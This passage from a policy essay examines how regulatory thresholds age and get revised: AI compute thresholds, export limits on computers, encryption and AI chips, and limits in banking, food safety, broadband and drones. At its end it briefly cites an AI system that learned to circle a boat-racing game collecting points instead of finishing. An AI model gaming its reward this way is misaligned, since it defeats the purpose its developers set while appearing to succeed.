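They accept that each question has possible answers, but two states with the same threshold might choose different answers, so a model would be covered in one state and not in the other. Developers would also have a reason to favor whatever accounting kept their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time auditing training records to catch them. A threshold based on a company's total spending would avoid most of these disputes.

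The proposal would help most with systems that a company hasn't released. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to recognize. A duty attached to the company applies throughout training. It can also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as protecting secret training methods or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. In the Hugging Face case, it would not have mattered whether the unreleased model had passed 10^26 operations. But under the state's reading, OpenAI would still have had no duty to report unless the law also defined incidents more broadly.

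SB 53 already moves partly in this direction, since its heavier duties depend on revenue and require a framework for the company's practices. But these duties apply only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold.

One objection is that small companies can build dangerous models, since the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. The AI laboratory that taught an open model to hack would fall below a $1 billion spending threshold, just as it falls outside SB 53 on the narrower reading. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the newest risks, which they expect to come from the five to ten American companies at the frontier. That limit is reasonable for a law meant to give early warning, but other developers soon pose the same risks. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic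 risk" in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

The proposal would also replace one disputed number with another. A revenue threshold is easy to check, but it would miss a company that has raised billions of dollars and has nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on research spending would catch that company, although the total depends on what its accountants classify as AI research. It would also catch a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software and builds nothing like a frontier model. To exclude the carmaker, the law would have to specify which kind of AI it covers, which would still require defining a model.

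A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how such a definition can accumulate criteria. Its list includes a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10^26 operations. The definition separately requires that the company's systems have frontier capabilities.

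In a mixed rule of this kind, the financial criteria would exclude small firms, so a compute threshold would only have to separate developers of large general-purpose models from companies like the carmaker. A low threshold such as 10^25 could do that for years even if it were imprecise, although it would still miss the small laboratory.

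## What happened to earlier thresholds for computing power?

The AI thresholds are too new to show how readily governments will revise them, but the United States has used numerical limits to restrict exports of computing technology for decades. Three of those limits, on computer speed, encryption key length and AI chip performance, became poorly suited to the technology. Officials raised the limit on computer speed five times in two and a half years, but took far longer to replace the measure it was based on.

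### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In the 1990s, an American company needed a government license to sell a powerful computer to many countries, because such machines can help design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. The Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Unlike the AI thresholds, this rating measured speed. Manufacturers calculated it from the computer's design by taking the number of operations each processor could perform at its maximum speed, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled, and combining the results for all the processors.

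McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that exporters needed a license for computers above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. Most of the disputes concerned Tier 3, a group of about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the Tier 3 limits in MTOPS. Military buyers had lower license limits until 2000.

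| Announced | License needed above (civilian buyers) | Advance notice needed above | New notice level took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000, under a law of Nov 1997 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| Feb 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Aug 2000 |
| Aug 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Feb 2001 |
| Jan 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Mar 2001 |
| Jan 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Mar 2002 |

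The limit above which computer exports to civilian users needed a license stayed at 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. In *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) counted seven revisions to the threshold since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold.

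Officials chose the limits largely by asking computer makers what they would soon be selling. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that in August 2000 officials expected machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000. This kept the limit just above ordinary commercial machines but made the government dependent on the industry's forecasts. The increase to 190,000 relied on a prediction that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was making one.

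### The notice period

Congress had tried to slow this down. According to Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), legislators acted after reports that Russia and China had obtained American supercomputers for military research sites, including nuclear weapons laboratories. Their 1997 law, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Several agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a license.

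The president could raise the 2,000 level only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

The six-month wait before each increase in the notice level was long for this market. President Clinton reported a new level of 28,000 MTOPS to Congress on August 30, 2000, and it took effect on February 26, 2001. It lasted 22 days, until a level of 85,000 replaced it on March 20, according to a government page that also carries a White House (2006) announcement. For about five weeks before February 26, exporters needed a license only above 85,000 MTOPS but still had to give notice of any sale above 12,500. The wait delayed each increase and added paperwork, but the notice level still rose.

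### Desktops and clusters

Apple's Power Mac G4, released in August 1999, made the problem famous. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reports that US export rules classed this desktop computer as a supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes a ban on sales in 50 countries, which Apple used in an advertisement.

The restriction was probably milder than a ban. TechJunkie lists the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. That was above the notice level of 2,000 but well below the civilian license limit of 7,000, so Apple could have sold one to a civilian buyer in China if no agency objected within ten days. The notice requirement stopped applying to this model early in 2000, when the notice level rose to 6,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Many would therefore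 have exceeded the 1996 license limit.

Officials could deal with faster desktops by raising the license limit. Clusters, in which many ordinary computers work together on one problem, were harder to control. In May 1999 an advisory committee told the Commerce Department that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit was then 7,000 MTOPS, and it applied to each machine. A country could buy computers that needed no license and link them to reach ten times the limit.

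Clusters were not perfect substitutes for supercomputers. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that they didn't match stand-alone machines. The State Department nevertheless thought clustering had made effective control impossible.

### What the auditors criticized

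GAO called the system ineffective in December 2000, and government and industry experts told its auditors that MTOPS was outdated. The rating depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. Experts who met in 1997 had already found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The auditors also found that the threshold no longer reflected military danger. The 1997 law required the president to consider every significant military use of computers at a new level. The August 2000 report to Congress covered 22 uses, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials told GAO in 2002 that the administration had based the limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at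 or below that level met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. A 2001 report from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

The officials' defense was reasonable, because limiting products that anyone can buy elsewhere protects very little. But a computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002. An AI threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have the same weakness if it rose with the leading models.

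### Replacing the measure

Dissatisfaction with MTOPS began long before these audits. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace it to a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, which concluded that advances in computing had made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) notes that experts had been suggesting alternatives since 1999. These ranged from counting processors to formulas that included memory and connection speeds, but all were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

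The law seemed to be another obstacle, since the 1997 statute named MTOPS. In July 2002 the Commerce Secretary, Donald Evans, told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in statute. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal of the statute in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207.

The government eventually changed the measure without amending the statute, which still refers to MTOPS. The Commerce Department convened a panel of experts in 2004, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, adopted the new measure in December 2005. President Bush then sent Congress a report under the 1997 law, and the change took effect in April 2006. Evidently, the administration could work around the legal obstacle Evans described once it had an agreed replacement.

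The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on long, precise numbers, which matter most in scientific work:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialized supercomputers. It is 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine built from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. Unlike MTOPS, the formula distinguished the machines officials most wanted to control from those they had given up controlling.

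The change also loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected license applications to fall by about 90 percent, a drop of six applications over six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of 29 computers licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license. Officials couldn't document how they had arrived at the 0.75 threshold.

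Some old choices carried over into the new unit. A separate limit for countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism was 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of the Intel 386, a chip from 1985. Officials set the new limit by calculating the 386's rating under the new formula and rounding it up. They also found a rule that still exempted some licenses for computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress, although the main control level had risen to 2,000 in 1998. The exemption had lasted eight years after losing its purpose. Nobody had defended it, and the bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure.

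The need to match other countries constrained American officials less than one might expect. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 while its Wassenaar partners stayed at 28,000, and the partners agreed to the American figure that December. After 2006, officials went back to raising the limit (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012; Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016).

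### Encryption keys

Encryption software scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key.

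From 1992, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using idle time on about 120 workstations. The following January, seven cryptographers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for systems that had to remain secure for twenty years.

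The U.S. government first raised the key-length limit for encryption exports. From January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that would let officials with legal authority obtain keys. President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption lists key recovery among the aims of the export controls. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. At the end of that year, the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

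In January 2000 the US government largely stopped using key length to decide which retail encryption software could be exported. After a technical review, companies could export such products to most countries with keys of any length. The code-breaking demonstrations contributed to the change, as did software companies' complaints about lost sales and several bills in Congress. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel had also ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case.

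The old limits continued to cause harm because products had been built to comply with them. Web servers had to support weak "export-grade" encryption to communicate with exported browsers, and many administrators never turned it off. The rules had also limited one kind of key, used to set up a secure connection, to 512 bits. These keys need to be much longer than the keys that encrypt the messages because attackers can exploit their mathematical structure. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, the paper *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and servers into using 512-bit keys and then break those keys. The researchers could compromise connections to 7 percent of the sites that used encryption among the million most popular.

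This resembles David's account of the typewriter more closely than anything in the history of MTOPS does. Changing the law was not enough, because thousands of administrators also had to update their servers. As of 2025, the Commerce Department's control list also still used 56 bits to help define which encryption products fell under its main controls, although exceptions let companies export most of them.

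### AI chips

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it met both of these conditions:

- It could transfer at least 600 gigabytes of data per second to and from other chips.
- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

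Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992. It transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

The limit on connection speed made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections waste computing time. A chip with slow connections might still be useful for smaller commercial tasks. But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by designing a chip that failed to meet one of them.

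Nvidia did so within about a month. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which had the A100's processing power but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a similar version of its newer H100 chip. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a license.

The Chinese company DeepSeek was able to work around the H800's slower connections when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips. It designed its software so that the chips calculated while they exchanged data. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the American AI thresholds.

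In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped connection speed as a condition but kept the processing limit of 4,800, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800. It also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have avoided the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. A second set of limits covered somewhat weaker chips, starting at a score of 2,400 for those with moderate density.

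Nvidia then designed the H20, with a processing score of 2,368. It was much slower than the H100 at calculation but had faster memory, which helps a finished model produce answers quickly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Three months later, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. Officials had first measured connection speed and processing, then processing and density, and for the H20 they added memory and connection speed.

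### What carries over to AI thresholds

The table compares how long each revision took after the misfit had become clear. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment.

| Limit | First clear sign of misfit | Revision | Gap | What changed | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, license level | Clusters reach 70,000 MTOPS, May 1999 | Limit rises to 85,000, Jan 2001 | 20 months | Number | Faster commercial machines |
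| Computers, MTOPS | Critical study, late 1995 | New formula, Apr 2006 | About 10 years | Measure and number | Clusters; poor ranking of machines |
| Encryption, 40 bits | Netscape message broken, Aug 1995 | 56 bits with conditions, Jan 1997 | 17 months | Number | Code-breaking; lost sales |
| Encryption, key length | Same | Any length for retail products, Jan 2000 | 4 years 5 months | Measure largely dropped | Industry, Congress and courts |
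| AI chips, connection speed | A800 announced, Nov 2022 | New rule, Oct 2023 | 11 months | Measure | Chips designed below the limit |

For computers and encryption, officials changed the number much faster than the measure. This supports treating the number and the measure in an AI threshold as separate problems. The chip rule is an exception, however. One department could rewrite it without persuading Congress or waiting for forty countries to agree, and the rule already contained a second measure that could replace the first. A change of measure may therefore be slow mainly when officials need wide agreement or have no replacement ready.

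There are good reasons to expect AI laws to change more slowly than export limits did. An export limit that is too low costs a company sales, so computer makers organized to raise it. A letter from an industry coalition prompted the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. An AI threshold that is too low mostly requires a developer to file reports and run tests, so the developer has less reason to campaign for a change. If the threshold is too high, the developers it misses have no reason to complain. Export officials can also act with little public process. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its 2006 formula without a formal comment period, because the usual requirements don't apply to military and foreign affairs.

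The computation used in AI training is also harder for outsiders to measure than the performance of a chip. Anyone could calculate from published specifications that the A800 was below the government's limit. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to publish the total, so outsiders may never learn that it stopped just short of 10^26.

Knowing where the hardware is would help only partly. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), Harold Johnson of the GAO explained that inspectors could check whether an exported computer was still in place but not how its owner was using it. An AI regulator that counted a company's chips would have the same problem. It would also need to know how long the chips had run, how efficiently, and on which model.

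## How have thresholds in banking, food safety, broadband and drones been revised?

American export officials could rewrite their computing limits with little public process, and exporters pressed them to do it. Thresholds in domestic law have changed differently. Congress reset the main threshold in bank supervision in one step, while a formula adjusts the merger-filing threshold every year. After 38 years, Congress replaced a zero limit on carcinogens in food, but only for pesticides. The US broadband definition comes up for review every year but rarely changes. Countries around the world adopted the same weight limit for drones, and some later lowered it.

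### The $50 billion threshold for banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used total assets as a proxy for that risk. Companies that owned banks and had at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter rules on capital, ready cash and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession.

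In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Economic growth explains little of this increase. The US economy grew by about 37 percent in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, and a threshold that grew at the same rate would have reached about $69 billion. Congress raised it further mainly because it had decided that midsize banks didn't need the rules.

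Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, was one of the banks that benefited. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion that day.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control its risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who underestimated those risks and were slow to make the bank fix the problems they found. Finally, it said that the looser rules after 2018, and a less assertive style of supervision, had made the supervisors less effective. The Federal Reserve's full review compares the rules SVB faced with those it would have faced without the changes:

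| Requirement | Rules in force | Without the 2018–19 changes | Old trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 | $50 billion in assets |
| First official stress test | 2024 | 2020 | $50 billion in assets |
| Full rule on cash and easily sold assets | Did not apply | SVB about $8 billion short in December 2022, $14 billion in February 2023 | $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure |
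| Counting paper losses on certain bonds | Optional | Capital $1.9 billion lower | Same |

Only the first two rows follow from the $50 billion threshold. The other two requirements had a different trigger under the old rules, which SVB would have met through its foreign business, so much of the most striking evidence in the review concerns that other threshold. The shortfalls were also small compared with the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The official stress tests of those years mostly assumed low interest rates, but SVB got into trouble because rates rose.

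The threshold probably mattered more through supervision. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve also doubled the size at which a bank moved to its large-bank supervisors, from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve estimates that the change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About 8 people supervised the bank before it moved to the large-bank group in 2021, and 20 did afterwards. The new team inherited satisfactory ratings, which made it harder to downgrade the bank. Michael Barr, who led the review, later said that much of SVB's risk had built up before it reached $100 billion, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors have stepped-up vigilance since SVB*. Under the old threshold, the bank would have had more supervisors in those years.

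The review acknowledges that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as the ABA Banking Journal noted. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican critic who is not related to Michael Barr, argued that the Federal Reserve already had every tool it needed. Supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings open against SVB when it collapsed, about three times the number at similar banks, which gives his argument some support. The law firm Davis Polk describes the review as a hurried self-assessment and considers a later report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general more independent. The 2018 change most likely contributed to SVB's failure, but one bank failure isn't enough to determine how much.

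Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, escaped most of the stricter rules because they applied to holding companies and it didn't have one, not because of any numerical threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains.

### Two thresholds in dollars

Inflation makes any fixed dollar threshold stricter over time. Indexing adjusts a threshold automatically, using a formula tied to a published measure. Two US reporting rules from the 1970s show what happens with and without indexing.

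Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to look for money laundering. The Treasury chose that number in 1972, when $10,000 could buy two or three new cars. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $73,000 in 2023. It was still $10,000, so banks were filing more than 20 million reports a year on sums much smaller than $73,000.

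The Treasury set the threshold by regulation, so it could change it without Congress. Congress ordered a review of the threshold in 2020. Investigators like having the reports and banks pay for most of the work, so the Treasury has had little reason to raise it. In March 2025, the Treasury instead lowered the threshold for check cashers and similar businesses in parts of California and Texas, requiring them to report cash transactions above $200. A Senate bill that October proposed raising the national threshold to $30,000 and adjusting it for inflation every five years. After inflation, $30,000 is less than half the value of the original threshold.

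Merger filings began in much the same way. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to notify the government before large mergers, with a main threshold of $15 million. Congress left it alone for 24 years. In 2000 it raised the threshold to $50 million, slightly more than inflation since 1976 would have justified, and ordered yearly adjustments to begin in 2005:

new threshold = $50 million × (latest gross national product ÷ gross national product in 2003)

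Gross national product is the total income of a country's residents. The formula gave a threshold of $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026. It can also lower the threshold, as it did in 2010 after the recession and in 2021 after the first year of the pandemic. These changes require no vote, and lawyers know the new threshold each January.

Indexing has kept the threshold equivalent to the $50 million Congress chose in 2000, even if that amount was too high. Filings fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, partly because the merger boom ended. The economist Thomas Wollmann later found that mergers between competitors became more common among the deals that no longer needed a filing. The 2000 law did not index the filing fees themselves, which stayed the same until Congress rewrote them in 2022.

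### Banks and the choice of an index

Bank regulators are now moving towards indexing too. When they wrote the 2019 rules, they said they intended to adjust the dollar thresholds periodically, according to a *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026). Seven years later, the main thresholds of $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion had not changed.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise some bank thresholds. According to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), the lower threshold for some requirements would rise from $100 billion to about $150 billion, and the top one from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Congress would have to change others, including the $100 billion threshold for stress tests. In testimony on December 1, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, described a plan to index the fixed-dollar thresholds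 every five years in the rules that the Federal Reserve writes alone. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that some had gone four decades without an update.

Choosing an index is a policy decision. The Federal Reserve (2026) used two different indexes in proposals it published on the same day in March. One follows consumer prices, and the other follows the dollar size of the economy, averaged over three years. The economy usually grows faster than prices, so a threshold tied to it rises faster and exempts more banks. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and the economy by 5 percent, a $100 billion threshold reaches $134 billion after ten years on the first index and $163 billion on the second. The first index suits a rule about banks of a certain real size, while the second suits a rule about banks large enough to damage the economy.

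Indexing the 2010 threshold to the size of the economy might have helped a little with SVB. The $50 billion threshold would have risen to about $71 billion by the end of 2019, roughly SVB's size at the time. The bank would have crossed it during 2020, about a year before it reached $100 billion. But total assets, indexed or not, were a poor measure of SVB's particular weakness, a concentrated group of customers with large uninsured deposits. American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks* reports that Bowman herself has complained that classifying banks by asset size ignores their activities and business models.

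### A zero limit in food

A threshold can also become stricter because measurement improves. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause effectively set the threshold at zero, so any detectable amount counted.

In the 1950s chemists could usually detect a substance in food at a few parts per million. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less. Suppose a processed food contained 20 parts per billion of a pesticide that caused tumors in rats. A laboratory in 1958 with a detection limit of one part per million would have reported nothing. Thirty years later a better instrument would have found the same residue, and the food would have been illegal under the same law.

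Pesticides made the problem worse, because Congress had written two standards for them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh risks against benefits when it set residue limits for raw crops. But if processing, such as turning tomatoes into paste, concentrated a residue above the raw limit, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, pointed out that the clause could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older and more dangerous one stayed in use.

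In 1988 the EPA tried to fix this without Congress by announcing that it would ignore cancer risks below about one in a million. A federal appeals court rejected the policy in 1992, holding that the law allowed no exceptions, however small the risk. A 1995 settlement committed the agency to decisions that could have ended the use of dozens of pesticides. Farmers and manufacturers now needed a new law, and environmental groups wanted better protection for children.

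Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996, with no votes against it in the House. The law replaced the zero standard with "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposure to a residue, and applied this new standard to both raw and processed food. It required the EPA to reassess more than 9,700 existing limits within ten years, with a third done within three years and two-thirds within six. The agency had completed about 99 percent of the reassessments by the August 2006 deadline.

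Congress fixed only the part of the law that threatened farming, so the old clause still applies to other food additives and to colorings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats. The agency says the process that causes the cancer does not occur in humans, but the rat studies were enough under the clause.

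### An annual review of broadband speed

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine regularly whether Americans are getting advanced internet service quickly enough. Congress made the review annual in 2008. To do it, the FCC has to decide what speed counts as advanced:

| Year set | Download speed | Upload speed | Time to download one gigabyte | Years until the next change |
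|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 200 kilobits per second | 200 kilobits per second | 11 hours | 11 |
| 2010 | 4 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second | 33 minutes | 5 |
| 2015 | 25 megabits per second | 3 megabits per second | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 2024 | 100 megabits per second | 20 megabits per second | 80 seconds | – |

Unlike the cash threshold, the broadband threshold became more lenient as it aged. By 2009, a connection of 200 kilobits per second still counted as advanced, although it could barely play a video.

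Under Ajit Pai, its Republican chairman from 2017 to 2021, the FCC considered the definition of broadband in each of its reports and kept it at 25 megabits per second every time. Raising the speed immediately makes the country's progress look worse. The FCC counted 19 million Americans without access to broadband in 2012, when the threshold was 4 megabits, and 55 million in 2015, when it was 25. The law requires the FCC to act if it finds that progress is too slow, so the definition affects how much power it can claim over internet companies.

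All three increases came under Democratic leadership. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the timing of the last one also suggests that politics mattered. The chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed raising the threshold to 100 megabits per second in July 2022, when each party held two seats. The FCC adopted the increase in March 2024, six months after a third Democrat joined. In August 2025, a Republican-led FCC proposed keeping that threshold but dropping the long-term goal of one gigabit per second that the 2024 decision had added.

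Other laws can keep an old definition in use. The 2021 infrastructure law created a $42 billion broadband program and used the 25-megabit standard to define "unserved" homes. That definition did not change when the FCC later raised its standard.

### The 250-gram drone

The weight threshold for registering drones is unusual because its authors published the calculation. In the autumn of 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), worried about a surge of Christmas sales, gave a task force made up largely of industry representatives a few weeks to decide which drones were too light to need registration. It reasoned as follows:

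1. An object that hits an unprotected person with 80 joules of energy has about a 30 percent chance of killing them.
2. A falling 250-gram drone reaches about 25 meters per second before air resistance stops it from accelerating, which gives it roughly 80 joules.
3. A drone fails once in every 100 hours of flight, over a city with 0.0039 people per square meter. One person in five is outdoors and exposed.
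4. The falling drone sweeps an area of 0.02 square meters.

Multiplying these gives the expected number of deaths:

0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^-8 per flight hour

The drone task force considered a risk of about one death in 21 million flight hours acceptable. Several inputs to that estimate were rough guesses. Crash tests for the FAA in 2017 showed that a drone transfers much less energy than a solid object of the same weight and speed, because it bends and breaks. On that evidence, the weight threshold could have been higher.

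The FAA adopted 250 grams as its registration threshold for drones in December 2015. China adopted the same threshold in 2017, followed by Canada and Britain in 2019 and the European Union at the end of 2020. The EU also requires the owner of a lighter drone to register if it carries a camera and isn't a toy.

Manufacturers designed drones to weigh just under the thresholds. In late 2019 the Chinese company DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams, had a good camera and could fly for half an hour. Japan's flight rules began at 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery. In June 2022 Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams, and the lighter version lost its advantage.

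Britain followed on January 1, 2026. Anyone who flies a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors must now pass an online test. The threshold was previously 250 grams. Owners must also register camera drones that weigh 100 grams or more.

The original calculation does not support the lower threshold. With the same shape and air resistance, a 100-gram drone would hit the ground with about 13 joules, a sixth of the energy of a 250-gram one. A 249-gram drone is no more likely to kill somebody than it was in 2015, but it can now film a neighbor's garden or fly into an airport's approach path, and far more people own one. Weight was a reasonable proxy for the risk of injury but a poor one for risks to privacy and airspace safety, which had become larger concerns. Britain and Japan lowered the weight threshold, while the EU's camera test addresses privacy more directly.

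### How often regulators plan to revise

These cases don't show how common planned revision is. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programs that committed in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and gathered new evidence to do so. They started from a legal report on a 1992 government-wide review and asked lawyers, officials and others for more examples. This produced 32 initiatives, most of them in environmental, health and safety regulation.

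McCray and colleagues eliminated more than half of the programs because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that agencies had carried out any of the reviews. Some of the remaining programs changed rules without studying their effects, while others only studied the effects. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case of anyone using them to adjust a rule.

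Five of the 32 initiatives (16 percent) qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. That share can't be generalized to all US rules, because the initiatives were not a random sample and several covered the whole government. It also doesn't reflect the last 16 years. But the low share is still informative, because people had suggested these initiatives as examples of regular revision.

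The EPA's air pollution program succeeded in revising its limits. Since 1980 the agency has had to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. It often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued, but it completed reviews for all six, tightening some limits and relaxing others. It also changed what it measured for soot and dust. The first limit covered all particles in the air. When studies linked illness more closely to small particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometers across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress had paid for a ten-year research program timed to inform the reviews.

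In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes but doesn't license aircraft. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the board's advice.

McCray and colleagues found that pressure for planned revision had come from outside the agencies, which rarely wanted it. Officials said that a rule that may soon change is hard to enforce, that reversing a decision looks weak, and that small budgets go to new rules first. Companies and campaigners didn't demand reviews either. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a bad rule they can plan around to a changing one, and that campaigners fear losing if they have to argue the same case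 again.

### When the proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases of governance misspecification, in which a rule's proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In one example from that field, a system trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

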